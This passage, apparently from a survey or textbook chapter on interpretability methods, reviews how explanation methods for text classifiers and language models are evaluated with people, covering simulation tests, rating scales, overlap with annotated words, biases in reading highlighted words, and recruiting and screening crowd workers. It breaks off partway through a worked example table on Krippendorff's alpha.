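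Neither rule is right for every purpose. Leaving out neutral answers favors an explainer that produces useless lists for difficult reviews, because those reviews are then excluded from its score. Counting neutral answers as failures treats a reader who is unsure the same as one misled by the words, although the misled reader is worse off. A paper can avoid the problem by reporting all three shares, as Bang and colleagues do in their supplement, or by requiring a guess on every text.

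Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, also count unsure answers as failures when evaluating their explainer, HEDGE. HEDGE repeatedly splits a text where the two sides interact least, so it can score a phrase such as "waste of good" as a unit. Nine Mechanical Turk workers received 100 IMDB reviews, each with the top phrase from every explainer, cut to at most five words. They guessed the model's prediction from each phrase or chose "N/A" if they couldn't. For one recurrent network, their guesses matched the prediction 89 per cent of the time with HEDGE, 85 per cent with LIME and 56 per cent with a sampled version of SHAP. With only 100 reviews, the four-point difference between HEDGE and LIME is too small to show which is better.

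Unlike the other experiments, this one showed workers the review alongside the phrases, but the results suggest that they didn't ignore the phrases and answer from the review. If they had, they would have agreed most with the most accurate model. Agreement was instead lowest, at 75 per cent, for BERT, the most accurate of the three models that HEDGE explained. The sample question in the interface also made it clear that workers should judge the phrase, because it used the sentence "Not a bad movie at all!" and marked Negative as the answer for "bad movie".

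Chen and colleagues suggest that BERT's result may reflect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The five-word limit could explain it just as well, because a short phrase leaves out most of the context, and their other tests indicate that BERT uses context more than the other two networks do.

### Reading the sentiment without learning about the model

Anyone who reads "awful, bad, bad, bad, horrible" can tell that the reviewer disliked the film, even without knowing that there is a classifier. Bang and colleagues asked their workers for the sentiment of the review and didn't mention the network, because they thought the general public wouldn't understand a question about a model's output. The students in the AIM experiment also judged the sentiment of the review.

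L2X's network was right about 90 per cent of the time, so workers could mostly match it by recovering the reviewer's true opinion, as a student model can match its teacher. Workers matched the network's label on 84.4 per cent of the 500 reviews, or 422, and the network probably misclassified about 50 of the 500. The same total of 422 could come from matching 405 of the reviews the network got right and 17 of those it got wrong, or from matching 380 and 42. The selected words would usually hide the network's mistakes in the first case and reveal them in the second.

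The AIM experiment can't distinguish these cases either. It compares the students' answers with the true label rather than the model's. The two labels are always the same here because the researchers used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, which they say avoids confusion. But a good explanation of a mistake should lead a reader to the model's wrong answer, and the experiment doesn't test this. If the researchers had included mistakes and kept the same scoring, they would have rewarded explainers for misrepresenting the model. Suppose the classifier labels a negative review positive because of the word "superb". An explainer that selected "boring" would lead the students to the true label and score well, while one that correctly selected "superb" would score badly. Bang and colleagues also used only correct predictions, so their results don't cover explanations of mistakes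 either.

Another experiment in the AIM paper gives evidence of how easily selected words can convey a label. AIM can pick words for either label from the same text. One reviewer gives a film with the actor Vinnie Jones 3 out of 10 but admires him in other films. AIM's list for Negative begins "poor, unfortunately, boring", and its list for Positive begins "superb, great". When the researchers gave the classifier words chosen for a particular label, it returned that label at least 98 per cent of the time, whichever label they had asked for. People would probably choose the same label from those words. An explainer that has access to the prediction can select words that reveal it to readers without showing them why the model made it.

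A correct explanation can also score poorly on human accuracy, since no worker would guess atheism from "Posting" and "Host", the words behind the newsgroup classifier's prediction. The test is a reasonable way to check whether a list of words makes sense to readers, but it is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful to the model.

### Predicting the model on new texts

A person who has learned how a model works should be able to predict what it will do next, which researchers call simulatability. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed two tests that isolate the effect of explanations on simulatability. They criticise three earlier studies, including Bang and colleagues' test of VIBI, for testing participants on the same texts used to present the explanations. They also found no earlier study that measured how well people predicted the model's output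 after seeing the same examples without explanations.

Their first test is called forward simulation, and it has four steps:

1. Participants study 16 texts with the true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They put the examples away and predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new texts.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output on the new texts a second time.

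The explanations never cover the texts in the test. The improvement from the second step to the fourth is the score.

In the other test, counterfactual simulation, participants receive a text, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the text. They predict the model's output on the edited version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original prediction. For example, the model labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and participants had to predict its label after "sucks" became "bothers" and a few other words changed. LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, and a small negative weight to "sucks". These weights suggested that the prediction would stay positive, and it did. Three of six answers were right without an explanation, and five of six were right with one from LIME or one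 other method.

Hase and Bansal balanced the texts so that participants could not succeed by reading the sentiment. Half of the predictions in the forward test were mistakes, split evenly between the two labels, so a participant who always gave the true label would score 50 per cent. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction. Participants also had to answer every question. An earlier test of the explainer Anchor let participants skip questions, which favours explanations that apply to only a few texts.

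Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics took the tests in person. Hase and Bansal wanted this background because the explanations involve probabilities, which many crowd workers might not follow. Some took part twice, and the data are 2,166 answers from 39 sessions. The texts were single sentences from film reviews. In a second task, a network used tables of facts about people to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

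The study tested four explainers besides LIME. Anchor lists words that, if kept in the text, preserve the prediction with high probability. The prototype method is itself a classifier and shows the most similar of its stored cases. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. The composite combines LIME with the other three. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the 95 per cent margin of error, for the forward and counterfactual tests combined.

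| Explainer | Film sentences | Income tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (± 9.6) | +11.3 (± 8.8) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (± 9.4) | +5.0 (± 8.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (± 9.7) | +1.7 (± 10.1) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (± 13.3) | +5.3 (± 10.1) |
| Composite | +3.8 (± 11.1) | +0.3 (± 10.3) |

On film sentences, participants averaged 62.7 per cent before seeing any explanations, and no explainer clearly improved on that. LIME clearly helped on the income tables. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test instead, the prototype method improved counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, and there was no other clear improvement. In total, two of the twenty comparisons were positive, and we would expect about one by chance.

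The results for text do not show that explanations are useless, because the margin of error for every explainer includes both an improvement of ten points and a loss of five. Hase and Bansal advise caution for this reason. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants in the second round had also seen the examples and questions before. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much people improve with practice alone.

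Balancing the texts also has a drawback. The text model was right on 81 per cent of ordinary test sentences, but half of its predictions in the forward test were wrong. The results measure how well participants understood the model, but they are a poor guide to how often someone would predict its output correctly in everyday use.

In one of the failures, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the prediction changed to negative. With explanations, participants gave the right answer only 7 times out of 13. LIME had listed all three of the replaced words but given each a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, so a participant who trusted it would have expected no change. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" kept the prediction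 positive, so it didn't apply to the edited version, which lacked that word.

### Editing a text to change the prediction

People may find it too difficult to predict a model's output after seeing only a few examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of models that estimate property values, in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight. A participant who can't add up all the influences on a prediction may still have learned that one word matters. Arora and colleagues therefore ask participants to edit the text to make the model less confident.

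The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 87.8 per cent for a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and 89.8 per cent for BERT. This addresses the main weakness of film reviews as test material, because crowd workers can't rely on their own reading of the text when they do little better than chance.

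Each session lasted 90 minutes and contained 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. For each review, participants first guessed whether the model had labeled it genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit it, and the screen showed the model's new label and confidence after each change. In practice rounds, most groups also saw highlights on the words that an explainer had scored highly, which updated as they typed, while the control group saw no highlights. For example, if "My" and "family" were highlighted in a review that the model had labeled fake, a participant could delete them and immediately see whether the label or confidence changed.

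Participants had to preserve the experience the guest described. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't add a complaint about the staff. The researchers discarded submissions that changed too much of the text and checked the rest by hand.

The test reviews had no highlights for anyone. Hase and Bansal's participants had reported difficulty remembering what they had learned, so Arora and colleagues inserted a test review after every two practice reviews. For the logistic regression, one group's highlights showed the model's actual weights, which makes them an accurate account of what it does. The results are in per cent, with the loss of confidence in percentage points:

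| Measure | Control group | Group with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the model's label | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| Labels reversed, practice reviews | 8.2 | 36.7 |
| Labels reversed, test reviews | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Average loss of confidence, practice reviews | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| Average loss of confidence, test reviews | 5.9 | 8.9 |

With the highlights on the screen, participants reversed more than four times as many labels as the control group. Once the highlights were gone, the two groups reversed about the same number. Much of the early success evidently came from editing whatever was highlighted, which requires no understanding. Participants still reduced the model's confidence by three points more than the control group, so they did retain something. Both groups guessed the model's label hardly better than chance.

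For BERT, highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients gave participants no advantage over the control group on the test reviews. Arora and colleagues also trained a linear model to imitate BERT, used its weights for the highlights, and listed its strongest cue words. But participants who had practised with these explanations could lower BERT's confidence significantly more than the control group could.

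This result is surprising because the weights describe the imitation, not BERT itself. A likely reason is that the weights are the same in every review. A participant who learns that "My" suggests a fake review can apply that to the next review, while a LIME score for "My" applies only to one review and may differ in another. If so, using feature attributions to explain one prediction at a time, as is usual, is poorly suited to teaching people how a model behaves in general. The experiment doesn't show that LIME's scores were wrong about the individual reviews.

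The editing task still lacks a control group with random highlights, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on the scores. More than 40 per cent of all edits fell on highlighted words, so highlights draw people's attention even when they are uninformative.

### Keeping the explanation from giving away the answer

In the forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed, a participant receives a text and its explanation together and predicts the model's output. Hase and Bansal object that many explanations make this trivial. Their participants' LIME displays included the model's predicted probability. Even without that number, a reader who had SHAP scores and the baseline could add them up to get the output, without learning how to predict it for a text shown without its scores. No explanation could do better on this test than one that simply stated the model's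 label.

The label can still leak after the scores are removed, as AIM's two lists for the Vinnie Jones review show. The choice of words can reveal the label to a reader, as it can to a second model, if the words already mean something to the reader. In the tests where workers name the label from ten words, the workers' score measures only this leak.

The cleanest solution is to withhold the explanation from the test texts. Participants must then apply what they learned from other texts, which they can do only if the explanations taught them a pattern. However, this also tests their memory. Counterfactual simulation relies less on memory because the explanation stays on the screen. That explanation concerns the original text, whose label the participant already has. Half of the edits to the text change the prediction, so the original label doesn't help participants guess the new one.

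A researcher who must show explanations during the test could at least measure how much they reveal about the label. One group would see the explanation without the text and try to name the label. An improvement by the main group would be meaningful only on texts where the explanation-only group fails.

Leakage matters less when the question is whether people work better with an explanation in front of them. An editor trying to get a review past a fraud detector would have the highlights on the screen, so the relevant figure is the 36.7 per cent from the practice rounds, which shows that the highlights are useful for that job. The editor would learn little from them, though, as the 16.0 per cent shows.

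### Simulating language models

Recent studies of language models often replace the participants with another model, which is cheaper and much faster. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains an agent with the same architecture as the model it is meant to simulate. The score is

Sim = ACC(AM(D), Y′) − ACC(AM_O(D), Y′)

where Y′ is the original model's output on the texts D, AM is the agent that receives explanations, AM_O is the agent that receives only the texts, and ACC is the share of outputs that an agent predicts correctly. AM also gets explanations for the test texts. The paper acknowledges that explanations written as sentences could leak the label at this point, and it uses only highlighted parts of the input, on the ground that they add no information to the text. That is too optimistic, because a trained agent can also learn from the choice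 of words.

Without special training, a general-purpose language model can also stand in for people. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicts how a question-answering model would respond to an altered question, both with and without seeing an explanation. The researchers used fixed templates to turn feature attributions into short written explanations. Explanations that cited whole sentences of evidence improved the predictions more than those that cited single tokens. Having a language model rewrite the explanations more fluently did not necessarily help GPT-5-mini, though the fluency would probably impress human readers more.

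*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) is subtitled "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations". This is the film-review problem again, since a capable simulator can answer many questions itself. If the target model is usually right, the simulator will match it without using the explanation. Subtracting the score without explanations, as the two previous studies do, removes the credit for these matches but leaves little room for explanations to improve the score. Balancing the questions by whether the target answered correctly, as Hase and Bansal did for people, would leave more room.

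*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs forward simulation in two phases, modelled partly on Hase and Bansal's test. Human users and language models judge the same task, which allows a check on whether the language models are an acceptable substitute for people. The explanations are the model's own accounts of its answers rather than feature attributions. These accounts usually state the answer, so a test has to use a different input from the one the model explained.

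## Asking people to rate explanations

Simulation tests take a lot of participants' time and can still leave wide margins of error. Many researchers instead show people an explanation and ask what they think of it, or compare the selected words with words people have marked.

### Rating scales

Hase and Bansal collected ratings alongside their simulation tests. Participants rated each explanation they saw from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" An explainer's score is the mean of its ratings. The researchers told participants to give a high rating to any explanation that showed the model's reasons, even if the prediction was wrong.

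In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked a slightly different question, on a five-point scale: "How convincing is this explanation as a justification of the predicted label?" An explanation could be a convincing argument for a label without showing why the model chose it, so a mean rating of 4 indicates different things in the two studies. One participant may also give a 5 where another would give a 3, so a mean rating is informative only when compared with other means from the same study.

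The table sets Hase and Bansal's mean ratings beside the change in participants' accuracy at predicting the model, in percentage points.

| Explainer | Film sentences, rating | Film sentences, change | Income tables, rating | Income tables, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | −1.9 | 4.61 | +5.3 |
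| Composite | 4.47 | +3.8 | 5.10 | +0.3 |

LIME has the highest rating for both kinds of data, but it clearly helped only with the tables. The composite has the second-highest rating for the tables and the smallest improvement. But the margins of error are too wide to rank the explainers in either column; LIME's 4.78, for example, has a margin of 1.47.

Hase and Bansal therefore also compared individual answers. In the counterfactual test, each participant rated an explanation and then predicted the model's output on an edited version of the text. If people can tell which explanations help them, higher ratings should go with a better chance of a correct prediction. In 640 answers about film sentences, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in that chance between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 ran from a loss of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 5.2. The result for the tables was almost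 the same.

They report no evidence that ratings predict how much an explanation helps, but add that they haven't shown there is no relationship. That caution is necessary because the study can't rule out that each step on the scale is worth 5.2 points. A rating of 7 would then be worth about 30 points more than a rating of 1, which would make ratings very useful, but that isn't a safe assumption.

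It is also unclear whether participants managed to ignore the model's mistakes. On film sentences, ratings averaged 4.44 for correct predictions and 4.12 for incorrect ones. On the tables, the averages were 5.09 and 4.64. Hase and Bansal report that neither difference is statistically significant, but the second looks hard to dismiss because each mean on the tables has a margin of error of only 0.27.

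### Choosing between explanations

People who struggle to put a number on an explanation may still be able to say which of several is best. In *CafGa* (2025), a paper on a tool for customising feature attributions, participants chose the most helpful of three attributions for language models in each of ten groups. In each group, one attribution was made by a person using the tool and the other two by the automatic explainers MExGen and PartitionSHAP. Each method can be scored by its win rate, the share of groups in which people choose its attribution. Random choices would give each of the three a win rate of about 33 per cent. A win rate shows which explanation people prefer, but not how good any of them is.

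Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, designed three tasks in which people's choices can be right or wrong:

1. **Revealing the better model.** Participants see a text that two models have put in the same class, with up to three pieces of evidence highlighted for each model. They choose the more reasonable model. One of the two is known to be less accurate.
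2. **Justifying a prediction.** Participants see only the evidence for a prediction that the model made with a confidence above 0.9. They guess the class.
3. **Helping with uncertain cases.** Participants see the prediction, its probability (below 0.7), the evidence for it and the evidence against it, but not the text. They guess the true class.

Participants also say whether they are confident. A right answer scores 1 if the participant is confident and 0.5 if not, while a wrong answer scores −1 if the participant is confident and −0.5 if not. In the first two tasks, "no preference" scores 0. If one worker gives a confident right answer, another gives an unconfident right answer and a third gives a confident wrong answer, the average score is (1 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.17.

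The models were convolutional networks that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and scientific abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question about the reviews, and one student or graduate answered each question about the abstracts. Half of the texts were ones the models had misclassified. The table gives average scores for six of the nine explainers, with reviews before the slash and abstracts after it.

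| Explainer | Better model | Justifying | Uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

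LRP passes the model's output back through its layers to the words. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find the phrases that contributed to the prediction, and the decision trees approximate the last layers of the network.

On the reviews, no explainer was significantly better than random words at helping workers identify the better model, even though one model had an F1 of 0.90 and the other 0.81. Agreement among the workers was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.05 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some seem to have judged the highlighting itself. When two explanations were about equally sensible, people preferred the one with more highlighted text, and some marked down evidence that ran across the end of a sentence. The decision trees usually gave less evidence for the better model, which may be why they scored poorly.

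The second task resembles the tests in which workers name the label from ten words, but it includes wrong predictions, which the tests of AIM and VIBI left out. LIME scored 0.74 on reviews the model had classified correctly and 0.64 on those it had misclassified, so its words led people to the model's answer almost as reliably when that answer was wrong. This helps people find out what the model got wrong, but it can mislead anyone who treats a convincing explanation as a sign that the prediction is right.

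In uncertain cases, participants evidently followed the model's prediction most of the time, whatever evidence they had, though the average scores don't show it. On reviews, random words scored 0.53 when the model was right and −0.43 when it was wrong, and LIME scored 0.50 and −0.45. Phrases chosen by LRP did best on the abstracts. In one case, the model labelled a computer-science abstract as physics, and LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients". The explanation helped because the participant recognised the phrase as a computer-science term, and they confidently chose computer science.

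### Overlap with marked words

A third approach asks people for their opinion only once. Annotators mark the words that justify a label, and researchers then compare every explainer's selected words with those marks. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, traces this practice to ERASER. The usual score is token F1:

F1 = 2 × |M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

where M is the set of words the explainer selected, H is the set that the annotator marked, and |M ∩ H| is the number of words in both.

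If an annotator marks only "nap" in the earlier example, "Great movie for a great nap!", LIME's F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67, because its top two tokens were "nap" and the exclamation mark. The gradient method's top two were "nap" and "movie", so it also scores 0.67. SHAP's were the two "greats", so it scores 0. If a second annotator marks "great nap", all three explainers score 0.50, because each has one of the two marked words. The explainers' relative scores therefore depend on a choice that two careful annotators could easily make differently.

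The result also depends on the choice to select two tokens. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists several alternatives, including the area under the precision-recall curve, which uses the whole ranking. If only "nap" is marked, LIME and the gradient method score a perfect 1 on this measure because they rank it first, while SHAP scores about 0.14 because it ranks it last of seven.

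Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that overlap may be low because the explainer is poor, the model is inaccurate, or the model reasons differently from people. The score can't distinguish these causes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, suggests that the words annotators highlighted in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, could serve as ground truth for explanations. Those words record the annotators' reasons well, but the model may have based its predictions on something else.

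Higher overlap went with higher ratings in one experiment. Banerjee and colleagues had language models copy out short passages as evidence and write a justification. Three bilingual annotators per language rated how convincing the justifications were, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the evidence's overlap with human annotations. The raters saw the justification but not the list of evidence, so the correlation is between two different parts of the model's answer. This result supports using overlap as a rough substitute for asking people whether an explanation is convincing.

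Open-ended replies usually have no marked words to compare an explanation with. Rezaee and colleagues use other language models as references, partly because they think human annotations often reflect people's expectations more than the model's workings. When Google's Gemini was the reference, their explainer ESCI scored 0.75 for agreement on the most important prompt sentence, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.85. But a language model that reads a prompt and a reply has no access to the workings of the model that wrote the reply.

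### How readers misread highlighted words

Using any of these opinions to judge an explanation means assuming that people take in what it shows. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 short review sentences with the words shaded red, and asked for each sentence: "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'X' was to the model?" The shading already showed the answer, and they had assigned it at random so that long and short words were equally likely to be dark.

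The workers gave 7,500 ratings, and a regression model separated the effect of the shading from everything else. Shading had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly understand the heat map. But other features also changed the ratings:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. At the same shade, "terrible" would seem more important than "bad".
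- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what mattered.
- Ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences.
- A word's rating also depended on how its shade ranked against the others in the sentence.

A repeat with German sentences and a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and order. Word length also had an effect when scores from Integrated Gradients replaced the random shading. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, also found the word-length effect on Wikipedia sentences, with both random scores and SHAP. With random scores, they found that a dark word made its neighbour seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York", and less important if they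 didn't.

These distortions can affect a comparison of explainers. If one tends to select long, emotional words and another selects short, neutral ones, people may rate the first higher even when both give equally accurate scores.

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. Bars of equal width above the words removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the shades to offset the predicted errors removed the drift over time but introduced a different distortion for long words. Neither remedy removed most of the other effects.

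### Why ratings cannot measure faithfulness

A rater can judge whether an explanation is faithful only by comparing it with what the model did. Raters usually see only the text, the prediction and the explanation, so they compare the explanation with their own reasons for the label. This does little harm if the model's reasons are similar to theirs, but if the model is right for the wrong reasons, they give an accurate explanation a low rating because it shows those reasons.

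For the newsgroup classifier, raters would prefer an explanation that named "God" and "belief" to the accurate one that named "Posting" and "Host". The false explanation would also overlap more with the words that annotators marked, and it would hide the classifier's fault. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more serious case, in which a judge receives both a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation. If the judge believes that the explanation gives the model's reasons, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

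Careful wording doesn't solve this. Schuff and colleagues asked explicitly about importance to the model, but one worker doubted that a full stop could matter and gave it a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color". Explanations written by language models add another problem, because they can change the rater's mind about the answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), reading a language model's argument for an answer, against it or both swayed people's judgements of how plausible the answer was.

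Banerjee and colleagues show how people's approval of an explanation can rise while its faithfulness to the model falls. They gave two language models texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali and asked for the justification either in the same language or in English, with the evidence always in the original language. Over three tasks, asking for English raised the evidence's overlap with human annotations in 16 of 24 comparisons, but in all 24, masking the evidence changed the model's label less often. For Hindi sentence pairs, one model's overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.47, while the share of labels that changed fell from 72 to 46 per cent. Some of that fall may be due to shorter evidence, since masking fewer words disturbs the text less. In one of the paper's examples, the model cited two phrases when its justification was in Hindi and only one when it was in English.

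The reply to this argument is that a faithful explanation doesn't help someone who can't understand it or won't read it. Ratings can detect that, and they are much cheaper than a simulation test. But they can guide a choice between explanations only if separate tests have shown that the explanations are about equally faithful. Otherwise, people may give the higher rating to the one that misrepresents the model in a more appealing way. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's first task avoids this problem because the researchers know which model is worse, and an explainer does better when its explanation of that model looks unreasonable.

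Some recent work on language models uses ratings in this limited way. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trains models to give explanations more consistent with their decisions. To check that the explanations still read well, three graduate students rated 80 of them for plausibility on a three-point scale, and the paper states that these ratings do not validate faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise uses human evaluation to check that gains in faithfulness haven't made explanations less plausible. It tests usefulness as a separate property, by having people use explanations to check a fact-checking system's decisions.

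## Recruiting crowd workers and checking their answers

The result depends on who the people are and how carefully they read, whether they name a label, predict an output or rate an explanation. Many experiments with explanations ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The person or laboratory paying for the work, called the requester, posted small jobs called Human Intelligence Tasks (HITs), and workers who met the entry conditions could take them. Other platforms work similarly. Requesters never meet the workers, so they have to judge them by their answers.

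Suppose a laboratory wants to compare LIME, SHAP and randomly chosen words on 150 film reviews. Workers read ten words from a review and guess which label the model gave it. With five answers for every combination of review and explainer, the laboratory needs 2,250 answers, or 75 workers giving 30 each.

### Instructions and training items

The instructions have to tell workers whether to name the reviewer's opinion or the model's label, and how to handle a list that contains both "superb" and "boring". Otherwise, careful workers will disagree with each other and look careless. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified 100 texts from a political science study themselves. Their agreement was 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. After they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and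 guidance for mixed cases, their agreement rose to 0.64. Some of that rise may be due to practice, because the same three people classified the same texts twice.

Training items show workers what a good answer looks like before the task begins. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, recruited MTurk workers to judge machine-written summaries. They defined each criterion, gave good and bad examples, showed some complete judgements and asked workers to restate the instructions in their own words. In a study of word lists, the training items should come from reviews that are not in the test, and should include every explainer equally often so that workers get equal practice at reading each one's lists.

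### Who may take part

Platforms call their entry conditions qualifications. Zhang, Mille and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States who had more than 1,000 approved HITs and an approval rate of at least 99 per cent. Past approval is a weak filter. As *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out, academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, whatever the quality of their work, so a bot or a careless worker can keep a nearly clean record. Amazon's Masters Qualification, which Bang and colleagues required in their test of VIBI, also depends on a worker's past record.

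A task-specific test is far more selective. Zhang, Mille and colleagues had workers judge three summaries on six criteria and compared the answers with their own. Workers who made at most one mistake moved on to ten longer HITs, about an hour's work in total. The table shows how many of the original 200 remained at each stage.

| Stage | Workers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Met the entry conditions and took the test | 200 | 100% |
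| Passed the attention check | 138 | 69% |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 | 13% |
| Finished all ten longer HITs | 12 | 6% |

Eight of the twelve then completed 30 more HITs within a week, with an alpha of 0.53. Another 276 workers, who had met only the basic entry conditions, did the same HITs with an alpha of 0.08. Screening workers by approval rate and experience had evidently not kept out people who answered more or less at random.

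Cleaning up the unscreened answers afterwards worked less well. Keeping only the 25 workers who had taken long enough to read the texts and had finished at least three HITs left alpha almost unchanged. MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers, raised alpha to 0.75 at its strictest setting, but left 12 of the 30 HITs with no answers.

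Workers who agree with each other can still be wrong. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the screened workers' scores and expert judgements was 0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.61 to 0.65. The interval is too wide to show that the workers were wrong, but the result is no evidence that the screening selected people who were right.

A 6 per cent pass rate causes a different problem when a study tests whether ordinary readers understand an explanation. Screening workers for effort, such as reading the instructions and finishing the work, does little harm, but screening for skill selects unusually good readers, who may make sense of lists that would puzzle most people. Human accuracy then rises for every explainer, and the differences between explainers may shrink.

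### Assigning texts and explainers

The laboratory should assign each worker to an explainer at random. If it posts the LIME lists on a Monday and the SHAP lists on a Saturday, a difference in accuracy might only reflect differences between the people who work on those days.

No worker should see phrases from two explainers for the same review, since one explainer's phrases can reveal how to read the other's. Chen and colleagues put phrases from several explainers on one screen when they tested HEDGE. Their sample question lists "bad movie" directly above "not a bad", from the same sentence. A worker who has read "not a bad" knows that "bad movie" is misleading, so the two answers don't test the phrases separately.

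Rotating the explainers across groups of workers lets every worker see all three without seeing any review twice. The laboratory splits the 150 reviews into three blocks and randomly assigns the workers to three groups. The first group gets block A from LIME, block B from SHAP and block C with random words. The second gets A from SHAP, B with random words and C from LIME, and the third gets A with random words, B from LIME and C from SHAP. Every review therefore appears with all three explainers. The order of the lists should also be random, because people speed up or tire as they go.

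### Attention checks and exclusions

An attention check is an item with a known answer that requesters insert to detect careless or automated responses. In Zhang, Mille and colleagues' test, the check was a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Sixty-two of the 200 workers failed it. Excluding them raised the average alpha on the test from 0.25 to 0.41.

Some checks fail attentive people. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, cite a survey with the statement "All my friends are aliens", to which one participant replied that we are all aliens if there is life elsewhere. Checks can also miss careless people. Douglas and colleagues cite another study in which 15 per cent of participants answered incoherently, and some of them, about 2 per cent of the whole sample, still passed the checks. They therefore recommend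 combining checks with other signs, such as response times, for which a common cut-off is one second per item.

Timing also exposed a worker who had passed both of Zhang, Mille and colleagues' tests but submitted most of the longer HITs in less time than it takes to read the article. Alpha among the twelve was 0.40 with this worker's answers and 0.45 without them.

A worker's disagreement with the model should never count as a failed check. A worker who keeps naming the wrong label may have received bad explanations, and excluding such workers would erase the effect the study is supposed to measure.

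Excluding workers who fail the checks can also make randomly assigned groups differ. Bang and colleagues found that LIME tends to select uninformative words. If each worker saw lists from only one explainer, more of the LIME group might get bored, click at random and fail the checks. Excluding them would leave the LIME group with more patient workers than the other groups. It is best to run the checks before workers see any explanation. If that isn't possible, the paper should report the number of exclusions for each explainer.

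Researchers need to decide how they will handle workers' answers before they collect them. For example, they must choose whether to exclude a worker after one failed check or two, where to set the time limit, how to treat neutral answers and whether to drop unfinished sessions. Four choices with two options each give sixteen possible results, and a researcher who tries them all can report the most flattering one. Preregistration prevents this by requiring researchers to post a dated plan on a public website before collecting data. Nakamura and colleagues preregistered a later part of their study, in which they randomly assigned each of 165 crowd workers to one of 15 sets of rules.

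### Measuring agreement

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often workers disagree about the same text with how often they would disagree if the answers were shuffled among the texts:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose three workers label five lists of words as positive (P) or negative (N) in two different studies.

| List | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
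| 1 | P P P | P P P |
| 2 | P P N | P P N |
| 3 | N N N | P P P |
| 4 | P N N | P P N |
| 5 | P P P | P P P |

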